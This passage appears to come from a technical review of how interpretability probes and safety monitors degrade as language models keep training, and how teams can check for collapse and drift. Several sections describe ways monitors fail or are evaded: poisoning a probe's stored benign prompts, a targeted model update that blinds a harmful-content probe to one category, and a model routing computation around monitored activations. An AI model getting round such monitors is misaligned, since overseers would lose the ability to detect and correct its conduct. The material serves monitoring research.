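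The failure also occurs with 64 words instead of 512. Under the plain loss, lowering $\gamma$ from 1.0 to 0.3 was enough to reduce the AUC to 0.79–0.81, about the level of the control. The word eight tokens back stayed readable at a much lower weight, with 95% accuracy at $\gamma = 0.03$ and no measurable harm. A head that ignores the activation can't get a low loss on that target, because it has to spread its guesses over 64 words.

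Dingeto concludes that designers should choose targets whose loss can't get low unless the head distinguishes the cases. Balancing the loss achieved this for his words, but the cap of 100 on $\beta_k$ limits how well it works for rarer targets. For a fact that holds in one window out of 10,000, the best constant output would have a balanced loss of only 0.056 nats, so the model could fall back on that shortcut. Much of what an auditor would most like to designate, such as attempts at deception, may be about that rare.

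### What a new verbalizer conveys

The explanations improved less on Pythia-160M than in the stories. When a new verbalizer named a word as occurring in the last 64 tokens, it was right 44% to 46% of the time across three RECAP models, compared with 0% to 6% across three controls. Caution alone doesn't explain this, because in the run that Dingeto examined most closely, the verbalizer also mentioned more of the designated words that were present (29%, against 7% for the control).

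Some false wording still affected the reconstruction. At a threshold of 0.02, 78% of the named words were grounded but only 44% were true, so at least a third were both grounded and false. A stronger verbalizer and reconstructor raised the share of true words to 57%, compared with 15% on the control.

The activations still contained the missing content. A fresh probe, set to find as many of the words as the verbalizer did, was correct about 80% of the time. Dingeto tried a larger reader, a direct reward for true statements and explicit training on absent words, but none of them closed the gap between the verbalizer and the probe. In his title, he advises training the model and not the reader, but changing the reader can help too. When Bazzani and Mossing gave a verbalizer twelve consecutive activations instead of one, it did better on a test about historical periods but showed no clear difference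 on their other tests.

A probe can also check the verbalizer's claims one by one. On RECAP models, fresh probes ranked true claims above false ones with an AUC of 0.965, compared with 0.823 on the control. Dingeto then simulated lying by replacing a true word in the explanation with whichever absent word best preserved the reconstruction score. The AUC was still 0.952 with RECAP but fell to 0.508 without it. The protection covered only the words designated in training. For the next 64 words in the frequency ranking, which had no heads, RECAP gave no advantage even when the false words were random (0.66, compared with 0.70 for the control).

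### After the heads are removed

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining, and they might drop the heads at that point. In the run where the word eight tokens back became unreadable without the heads, Dingeto also tracked the presence of the 64 designated words. He fitted fresh probes for it at each step in the table as the model continued training on web text. The paired figures are for two groups of designated words, divided by frequency.

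| Steps without heads | AUC, designated words | AUC, same words in the control | AUC, undesignated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 / 0.992 | 0.768 / 0.796 | 0.808 |
| 250 | 0.827 / 0.849 | 0.769 / 0.795 | 0.805 |
| 1,000 | 0.806 / 0.823 | 0.771 / 0.795 | 0.810 |
| 2,000 | 0.789 / 0.812 | 0.770 / 0.793 | 0.802 |

Almost three quarters of the gain over the control disappeared within 250 steps, or about 16 million tokens. The training with heads that produced the gain had run for 500 million tokens, although the content may have become readable well before the end. Further training on fresh text of the same kind as before gave nearly the same figures at step 2,000, so the switch to web text didn't cause the loss.

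Stale probes can't explain these losses, because Dingeto never reused a probe from one point to the next. The losses therefore show collapse at the tap, at least for linear probes. They are also unlikely to come from the signal merely shrinking while the probes' penalty on large weights stayed fixed. An earlier version of the analysis let each probe use a penalty up to a thousand times weaker, and every AUC agreed to three decimals.

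RECAP's content is lost surprisingly quickly, given that the small models studied by Luo and colleagues kept representations from pretraining long after fine-tuning had changed their output. One possible reason is that those representations had developed because they helped with prediction, and fine-tuning then put no consistent pressure on the models to change them. RECAP's content is there only because the heads require it. If it interferes with prediction even slightly, the next-token loss produces small but consistent gradients against it, which the Adam optimiser can turn into updates of normal size. No experiment has tested this explanation.

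A model may need ongoing training to retain even content that the next-token loss supports. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed twelve linguistic concepts through 19 checkpoints of two larger Pythia models. They measured how much the directions that encode a concept overlap with the directions to which the next-token loss is most sensitive. For some concepts, the overlap stayed high or returned repeatedly during pretraining. They suggest that learning a concept may therefore require continual reinforcement.

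Dingeto also tried to keep the content readable with less computation by applying the head loss only at every tenth step. After 2,000 steps, the AUCs for word presence in the two groups were 0.849 and 0.900, and probes identified the word eight tokens back 89% of the time. His description of this as retaining most of the decodability is true for the word eight tokens back, where about 88% of the gain over the control remained. For word presence, only 37% and 54% of the gain remained in the two groups. He did not measure how this schedule affected next-token loss.

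Restoring the content later would be slow. At $\gamma = 0.1$, the heads were still near chance at identifying the earlier word after 400 steps of the original training. A developer who wants the content to last would therefore do better to keep the heads running than to add them back before an audit.

### Whether collapse and drift can still occur

Dingeto describes RECAP's design as addressing both collapse and drift. The heads learn together with the model, so no frozen probe becomes outdated, and the targets come from outside the model, so it has no self-generated target to collapse into. These arguments are sound for the designated facts while the heads are running, but they don't rule out collapse or drift in the model as a whole.

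An external target protects only the distinctions needed to predict it. When Dingeto gave heads to only some of the story slots, probe accuracy on the others fell from 0.21–0.27 to 0.10–0.15. If those slots were the place and the object, chance accuracy was 0.083, and most of the accuracy above it was lost. But on Pythia-160M, words the heads weren't trained to predict stayed at the control's level in all eight runs with heads. Model size may explain the difference, or how much of the activation the heads used, but Dingeto doesn't test either.

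The representation of the designated facts can still drift, because the objective doesn't keep it in a fixed direction. If training rotates or stretches the activations, a head's weights can change to match, and its loss stays the same. A probe that an auditor fitted earlier doesn't adjust this way, so the auditor would have to refit it or map the new activations back to the old ones.

Experiments with a probe penalty show how much the training probe and the auditor's probe can come to differ. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), the AUC of the original harmfulness probe fell from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 within 50 updates, whether the researchers kept the training probe fixed or refitted it. A new linear probe still reached 0.84–0.86. The penalty acted at layer 19, but original probes lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward, so reading from a different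 layer would often not have helped. RECAP's loss doesn't push against a probe's direction, so it could cause much less drift, but Dingeto doesn't report testing a frozen probe on a model during RECAP training.

### Stored content that the model does not use

A fact can be perfectly readable and have no influence on the output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that adds three numbers $i$, $j$ and $k$. One hidden unit contains $i+j$, another $i+j+k$, and another $k$. The output layer uses only the unit with the full sum. A probe recovers $i+j$ and $k$ without error, but changing those two units doesn't change the answer.

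Something similar happens in trained language models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model gave the wrong value when it had to recall one from its prompt. In one set of these errors, a linear probe on the final layer still recovered the correct value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the chance rate.

RECAP makes this more likely, because the heads reward the model for storing a fact and not for using it. Dingeto found a change of about 0.003 when he replaced activations at the tap, but he doesn't give the unit or the procedure, so the number supports at most his own reading that the effect is tiny.

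A tiny effect would not show that the model ignores the fact, either. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) points out that a model may hold the same information in several places and read only one of them. Changing an unused copy has no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information. In Pythia-160M, later layers can attend to the position where a word occurred, so they don't need the copy at the tap. To test whether the model uses the fact, researchers would have to remove every copy of it and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test of this kind, which erases a property from a representation and measures the effect on behaviour.

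An auditor who checks an explanation against a RECAP probe therefore learns what the activation contains, but not whether the model acted on it. Dingeto acknowledges that a model could route its computation around the part the heads monitor.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

An older design, the concept bottleneck model, tries to guarantee that the model uses the chosen concepts as well as storing them. It predicts a set of named concepts from the input, then predicts its answer from those concepts alone. If it classifies a bird from "red wing" and "short beak", an auditor can see which concepts led to the answer and correct any that are wrong.

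In practice, the concepts carry more than their names suggest, a problem called leakage. A concept's predicted value is usually a graded number, so it has room for other information. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), a model recognises a photograph as showing a man partly by encoding the name of a basketball team in the value for "young". Accuracy doesn't reveal this, since leakage often improves it. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines this form of leakage with mutual information. It occurs when

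$$I(\hat C_i;\,Y) > I(C_i;\,Y),$$

that is, when the predicted concept $\hat C_i$ tells more about the answer $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does.

A low leakage score can be misleading too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs with one seed and found an average leakage score of 0.052 for the standard design and 0.002 for the lowest-scoring one. The lowest-scoring design predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts, so training did not reward encoding extra information in them.

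RECAP does not limit what else the activation may contain. It has no bottleneck for information to leak through, but nothing requires the model to use the designated facts either. A concept bottleneck forces the model to use the concepts, so encoding other information in them can lower the training loss.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, combine elements of both at a much larger scale. Their Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, splits its last activation into three parts before predicting a token:

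$$h = \hat k + \hat u + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat k$ is a weighted sum of vectors for named concepts, $\hat u$ is a similar sum for unnamed ones, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever is left over. An extra loss trains the concept weights on labels from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. Training also randomly drops $\varepsilon$ so that the model doesn't depend on it. The output layer is linear, so each token's score divides exactly into contributions from the three parts. Because $\varepsilon$ is defined as the remainder, the division would be exact even if the named concepts meant nothing. Madsen and colleagues therefore measure separately how accurately the model predicts concepts and how much of its output depends on them.

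They found that the concept module reduced performance slightly, and that this loss did not grow as training compute increased a thousandfold, while their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This makes it more plausible that large models could keep many facts readable with only a modest loss of performance. It doesn't establish how much RECAP would reduce performance, because Steerling's concepts sit just before the output, where the model can use them for prediction, while RECAP's heads require the middle of the network to hold facts that the model may not need to predict the next word.

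## Checking for collapse and drift in an interpretability pipeline

A team that reads a model's activations during training has to test at each checkpoint whether its tools still work. It can run the tests for collapse and drift one at a time, starting with the one that takes the least work, and stop at the first good result. If a frozen linear probe is as accurate as before, a well-fitted new one would be too, so the content can't have collapsed for linear probes.

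### Before training starts

The team needs a fixed, labelled test set, because a change of texts can look like a change in the model. Measuring false alarms takes many benign examples. Each of Duan's monitors had at most 1,000 examples, and the 30% kept for testing included about 150 benign prompts, so the 1% false-alarm threshold depends on the one or two with the highest scores. Shire and Kim's *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* uses 1,000 benign prompts to set thresholds in one group of experiments and 5,000 in another. A measured rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points with 150 prompts and 0.14 points with 5,000.

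Realignment needs unlabelled texts and their activations from the old model. Saving 7,000 activations of 4,096 numbers each takes about 57 megabytes at two bytes per number. At that width, an affine map has 4,097 unknowns for each output coordinate, so fitting it on fewer than 4,097 texts requires a penalty on large entries.

The team should also fix its alarm thresholds in advance, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a disappointing result. Duan did this for AUC, with alarms for a drop of 0.05 or a final value below 0.70, and considered only probes that started at 0.75 or higher. Shire and Kim use the false-alarm rate instead, and count a probe as damaged if the rate at its deployed threshold at least doubles or at least halves. The team should also set an alarm for recall at that threshold, for example a drop of ten percentage points.

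To learn what caused a failure, the team needs a control run on the same data without the interpretability objective. A full-length control doubles the compute needed for training. The team could use less compute by starting the control from one checkpoint and stopping it at the next.

### The steps at each checkpoint

| Step | What it needs | If the result is good | If the result is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
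| Frozen probe | The stored test set | Continue training | If only the error rates at the threshold moved, reset the threshold. If AUC fell, realign. |
| Realigned probe | Unlabelled texts, run through both models | Use it, with a new threshold | Fit a fresh probe |
| Fresh linear probe | Labelled training texts, run through the new model | Replace the frozen probe | Compare with the control run and look elsewhere |
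| Fresh probes at other layers and positions | The same labels and more activations | Move the monitor and record a collapse at the tap | Try a nonlinear probe |
| Small nonlinear probe at the tap | The same labels and a control task | Record a loss of linear readability | Return to an earlier checkpoint or change the objective |

If a probe's labels describe the text, such as whether a prompt asks for a weapon, they remain valid as the model changes, and the only extra work for a fresh probe is running the texts through the model again. If the labels describe the model's conduct, such as whether it lied, someone has to judge new answers at every checkpoint. The same applies to the test set for the frozen probe.

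Realignment is most useful when labels are expensive or a company has many probes, because one map per layer serves all the probes at that layer. It can fail even when the information survives. Shire and Kim describe a concurrent study of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B in which label-free alignment recovered much of the lost accuracy, but in some cases fell short of a refitted probe or did worse than the frozen one. A failed realignment is therefore a reason to fit a fresh probe, but is not by itself evidence of collapse.

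If the pipeline also produces explanations in English, the team can check the claims in them against the probes' predictions. Dingeto tried this on his synthetic stories by flagging any claim that a fresh probe contradicted with more than 90% confidence. On the standard model, all 27 flags were correct, but the explanations contained 733 false claims about details the activation could have held. The probes' confidence was too low to check 63% of the claims about such details. On the model trained with RECAP, it was high enough to check all 1,200, and none was false. These figures come from one scenario and one seed.

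A claim that agrees with the probe may still have no effect on the reconstruction. Flipping each claim tests for this, but it requires a second language model to write the edits. Dingeto found that replacing the claim's words with a neutral filler and rescoring the explanation takes less compute and agrees almost perfectly with the flip test (AUC 0.997). Finding a private code still requires swapping in an independent reconstructor.

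### An invented case

Suppose a company continues training a model with a reconstruction pull at layer 16, where it has a probe that detects whether a prompt contains personal health information. Before this training, the probe's AUC is 0.95 on 1,000 prompts of each class. If both classes have normally distributed scores with equal spread, the probe catches 50% of the prompts containing health information at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

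All the numbers in this example are invented. After 2,000 steps, the frozen probe's AUC is 0.71, which sets off the alarm. With the threshold reset to a 1% false positive rate, the probe's recall is only 6%. The table shows two ways the investigation could go from there.

| AUC after 2,000 steps | If the cause is drift | If the cause is collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, layer 16 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
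| Realigned probe, layer 16 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Fresh linear probe, layer 16 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Fresh linear probe, layer 12 | not needed | 0.94 |
| Small nonlinear probe, layer 16 | not needed | 0.74 |
| Control run, frozen probe, layer 16 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Control run, fresh linear probe, layer 16 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

In the drift case, realignment brings recall back to 45%, and the company could stop there or fit a fresh probe to recover the remaining five points. The frozen probe did almost as badly on the control run, so ordinary training caused most of the drift, and removing the pull would not have prevented it. The company should expect to repair the probe again at later checkpoints.

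In the collapse case, no probe at layer 16 recovers the content. The probes' AUCs differ by at most 0.03, and each has a standard error of about 0.01, so their ranking means little. The control run kept the information, which suggests that the pull caused the loss. The company can move its monitor to layer 12 for now, but an autoencoder that reads layer 16 still won't report health information reliably. To fix that, the company has to return to a checkpoint where the fresh probe worked and continue training with a weaker pull or an auxiliary head for this content.

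### AUC and the deployed threshold

Shire and Kim's results are the best evidence for tracking error rates at the deployed threshold. They took 16 updates between public versions of open models and made 18 comparisons, each with a frozen probe whose threshold had flagged 1% of benign prompts. Nine comparisons mostly involved base models turned into assistants, and the false-alarm rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine mostly involved updates to models that were already assistants, and the rate at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and Duan's criteria would not have flagged any of the 18 comparisons. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not explain the contrast.

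| Update | Change in false-alarm rate | Recall before and after | AUC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1, base to assistant | × 17 | 40%, 79% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Mistral 7B assistant, v0.1 to v0.2 | × 0.06 | 74%, 37% | 0.978, 0.973 |
| OLMo-2 7B, preference-trained to final version | × 1.06 | 83%, 84% | 0.986, 0.986 |

A probe's recall and false alarm rate need to be read together. When Mistral became an assistant, the probe's recall doubled, which would look like an improvement to anyone who didn't also see that false alarms had risen from 1% to 15%. The update from v0.1 to v0.2 nearly eliminated false alarms but halved recall, so a team that monitored only user complaints would have seen it as an improvement.

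Shire and Kim also tested a way to estimate the change in false alarms without new labels. It uses the stored benign prompts, whose scores have mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$ on the old model and $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ on the new one. With $T$ for the threshold, the estimated ratio of the new rate to the old one is

$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\left((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\right)}{1-\Phi\left((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\right)}.$$

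Suppose the benign scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 2.33. If an update changes the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.1, the estimated false-positive rate rises from 1% to 4.8%. This estimate uses the mean and standard deviation of all 1,000 scores. Counting the prompts above the threshold would be simpler, but only about ten are above it before the update.

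Across many layers of the models in the first group of updates, this estimate flagged 92% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. An alarm built from Duan's AUC criteria flagged only 2% of the damaged cases. A general test for any change in the distribution of scores flagged more of the damaged cases than the estimate did, but it also flagged almost half of the harmless ones.

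Resetting the threshold using stored benign prompts brought the average false-alarm rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The stored prompts have to resemble real traffic, and the team has to protect them from tampering. With 1,000 stored prompts, the threshold sits near the tenth-highest score. An attacker who replaces ten of them with very high-scoring harmful prompts can raise the threshold to around those prompts' scores. In Shire and Kim's test of this attack, the probe caught between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts.

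A realigned probe also needs a new threshold. Shire and Kim realigned probes with a penalised least-squares map and kept the old threshold. AUC held up, but the false-alarm rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all nine cases in each of three groups of updates. With a pure rotation, it missed by that much in six, four and three of the nine cases in the three groups. The least-squares map probably did worse because it predicts an average activation, and averages vary less than real activations. The 1% threshold lies in the tail of the scores, where a small change in spread has a large effect on the false-alarm rate.

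Overall rates can also hide a failure in one category. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and wants the probe to miss one kind of harmful prompt. For one of three targeted categories, the attack worked in three of five training seeds without setting off either the AUC alarm or the false-alarm estimate. A check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category, which the attacker had not trained on, flagged every successful attack. They designed this check after seeing the attack, so it has not been tested against an attacker who expects it. Ordinary training might also lower recall more in one category than in others, so recall is worth reporting for each category even without an attacker.

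### Why perplexity and confidence are poor alarms

Every training run already records the next-token loss, but steady perplexity isn't good evidence that the activations are healthy, because the loss is an average over all tokens. If a fact helps with one token in a thousand, and losing it raises the loss on that token by 1 nat, the average loss rises by 0.001 nats and perplexity by 0.1%. That rise would go unnoticed in Dingeto's experiments on Pythia-160M, where the loss varied by as much as 0.06 nats between seeds. The loss may not rise at all, as in his runs with the reconstruction pull. Duan cites an earlier result of his own in which compressing a model damaged sparse-autoencoder features while perplexity stayed stable.

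A probe's confidence is no better. In the toxicity experiments by Sahoo and colleagues, it stayed high after the AUC had fallen to chance.

### Controls and the errors they catch

A team should first run the whole procedure on a model that hasn't changed. Shire and Kim ran one Mistral model on two types of graphics processor and found bit-identical activations at only one of 17 layers. The false-alarm rates differed by less than 0.3%, which ruled out hardware as an explanation for their results. They also confirmed that each LoRA adapter reproduced the base model's activations exactly before its first training step, a check that catches errors in the software that extracts activations. Errors also arise when a new version comes with a different chat format or default system prompt, because the text that reaches the model then changes along with the weights. This happened in three of their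 updates.

Dingeto found a more drastic problem while setting up his experiments. Recent software loaded some models with 16-bit numbers by default, and in that format the Adam optimiser destroyed all the weights in a single step. The loss and gradients were still finite, so an automatic check for numerical errors would have missed it. A frozen probe run after the first few steps would probably have caught it.

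Both of Duan's controls for realignment, a random rotation and a map fitted on shuffled pairs, should make the frozen probe fail. If the probe still works after the random rotation, its score doesn't depend on the direction it is supposed to read, and the test set may contain a shortcut such as the length of the activation vector. If it still works with the map fitted on shuffled pairs, the map isn't using the correspondence between the two models. A team could make the shuffling test stricter by shuffling only among texts on the same topic, which preserves the topic but breaks the match between individual texts.

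Related examples have to stay on the same side of the split between fitting and testing. Otherwise a fresh probe can score well on texts that nearly match those it was fitted on, and that score may hide a collapse. Duan removed exact duplicates and kept examples from the same template together. In some of his story experiments, Dingeto tested probes only on combinations of slot values that were absent from the fitting data. The model's training data can also overlap with the test set. Before fine-tuning, Shire and Kim removed 7,598 examples from one dataset and 2,243 from another because their prompts appeared word for word in the probe data. Even so, eight pairs of texts across the probe splits differed only in capital letters or spacing.

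Probing for content that the training objective never targeted shows whether a change is specific to the targeted content. After Dingeto removed the heads, the AUC for the designated words fell close to the control model's level, while the AUC for undesignated words hardly changed. If both had fallen, the cause might have been general damage to the model or poorly fitted probes.

A control with mismatched activations measures what a probe scores by luck. It compares the probe's output for one text with the facts of another, so the score should be at chance. Dingeto first created the mismatch by shifting his data by one row, and the control scored 0.163, well above chance, because neighbouring rows often came from two positions in the same document and shared many facts. Shifting by half the dataset brought the score down to exactly chance. The inflated baseline would have favoured his argument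 that specific facts were missing from the activations, because it made probes look worse. Teams building this control should pair texts from different documents.

### Effective rank and kernel alignment

Probes test one property at a time, so a team may also want a general measure that needs no labels. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the activations really use. It starts from the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix, which give the variance along each principal direction. Dividing each by their sum gives the shares $p_i$, and

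$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right).$$

The negative of the sum is the entropy of the shares. The effective rank is 10 if ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity RankMe, a name taken from earlier work on image models. Some papers divide it by the number of dimensions, so it lies between 0 and 1.

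Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models on the same texts. With $H$ and $H'$ for their activation matrices, one row per text and each column centred on zero, the linear version is

$$\text{CKA}(H, H') = \frac{\lVert H^\top H'\rVert_F^2}{\lVert H^\top H\rVert_F\ \lVert H'^\top H'\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 when the two sets of activations have the same geometry up to rotation and overall scale.

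Effective rank and CKA both weight directions by their variance, so they can miss the loss of a low-variance direction that matters. Suppose activations have three independent directions with variance shares of 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, and the last direction carries the fact that a safety probe reads. If training deletes that direction, the shares become 0.5 and 0.5. The effective rank falls only from 2.10 to 2.00, and the CKA between the old and new activations is 0.9999.

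Effective rank can also fall when the activations have lost no information. If training instead doubles one of the two large components, its variance grows fourfold and the effective rank falls from 2.10 to 1.69. This drop is four times as large as the one caused by deleting a direction, but a newly trained probe could compensate for the doubling by changing its weights.

Li and colleagues found evidence that low-variance directions matter in real models. When they removed the ten largest principal directions from Pythia-1B's activations, its accuracy on multiple-choice science questions went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about chance with four answers. Five other models gave similar results. A variance-weighted measure therefore gives little weight to much of what these models need.

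The measure also depends on how many texts the team uses. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 activations can't have a rank above 999, however many dimensions the model has. Li and colleagues say their spectral measures need around 10,000 samples.

A sharp fall in effective rank compared with the control run is a good reason to refit the probes for every property the team cares about. All of the steps are still needed when effective rank is stable or CKA is high.

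### Rank changes during post-training

Researchers have not yet settled how effective rank normally behaves during post-training. Li and colleagues found that the effective rank of a version of Llama-3.1-8B rose during supervised fine-tuning on example answers and again during preference training, then fell during reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards. As it fell, the model's solutions became less varied. After reinforcement learning, the model did better than before on a set of competition mathematics problems when it had 16 attempts at each, but worse when it had 256. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational.

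Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, report the opposite trend for supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters in several stages, mostly with LoRA, and measured every checkpoint on the same texts. In the sequence they report in most detail, the model learned general instructions, mathematics, code and safety in turn, and its effective rank, as a share of all dimensions, fell from 0.74 to 0.58. They then trained each checkpoint on a new task with the same small training budget, and the score on that task fell from 71.0 to 60.7 over the sequence.

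The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different measurements and different sequences of training stages. Li and colleagues used the last token at the last layer, while Liu and colleagues pooled many tokens and looked at several layers. The evidence from Liu and colleagues is weaker than their conclusions suggest. They write that performance on the trained tasks rose at every stage, but their table shows it falling from 67.5 to 66.9 after the code stage. Some of their tables list planned checks and expected interpretations without results. In the sequence they describe in detail, rank and the ability to learn both decline as training continues, so the amount of training could explain both declines.

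*GRRR* (2026) looked at weights instead of activations. Across 29 transitions between training stages, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning left the singular values of the weight matrices almost unchanged, even when the models behaved differently. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs along different directions, and post-training mainly changed those directions. This fits with drift, since a probe can become less accurate when the content it reads moves to a new direction. The result doesn't rule out collapse, because a matrix can keep all its singular values and still stop passing on a fact.

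A broad measure may be more useful for predicting broad failures. *Collapse-Aware Regularization for Reliable Reasoning Under Distribution Shift* (Vo and Nguyen, 2026) combined effective rank with the average cosine between activations, which rises when they point in similar directions. On four reasoning benchmarks and three models, the combined score tracked errors on unfamiliar problems better than validation loss or the model's confidence did. Choosing checkpoints by this score improved performance on harder or differently worded problems, with little loss on familiar ones. These results concern reasoning in general and don't establish that the score would detect the loss of a single fact.

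Rank loss has a longer history in reinforcement learning. *No Representation, No Trust* (Moalla, Miele and colleagues, 2024) studied agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that collects experience, makes several passes over it and limits how far each update can change the agent's behaviour. The paper defined rank as the smallest number of directions that account for 99% of the variance in the last hidden layer. Rank declined in five of six Atari games and in seven of eight tests with simulated robots. More passes over the same experience made it decline sooner. In some cases, rank and the agent's performance collapsed together.

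In a collapsed agent, most neurons in the last hidden layer were inactive, so the network's output barely depended on its input and the agent chose actions almost at random. The entropy of its choices was high, so an alarm for low entropy would have missed the failure. An extra loss term that limited changes in that layer made the collapse less severe. These were small networks playing games, and they lost nearly all information about their inputs at once. A language model that still predicts text well is more likely to lose particular facts, which is harder to detect from rank.

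### When to refit a deployed probe

Published advice on refitting probes comes mostly from researchers who don't run the deployed systems. Duan recommends checking every monitor after any fine-tuning, including small LoRA adapters, and making only quick spot checks after quantization. Shire and Kim cite Das and Fioretto, who advise retraining probes after fine-tuning and recalibrating them after model updates. Shire and Kim's closest example of routine practice is from computer security, where Berlin recalibrates a detector's false-alarm rates on benign data at every release.

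Little is public about what AI companies do with their probes when they replace a model. Kramár and colleagues describe a failure at Google caused by a change in the inputs, in which probes trained on short prompts did not generalize to very long ones. Shire and Kim assume in their study that a probe stays frozen when the model is replaced, but they don't claim that any company does this.
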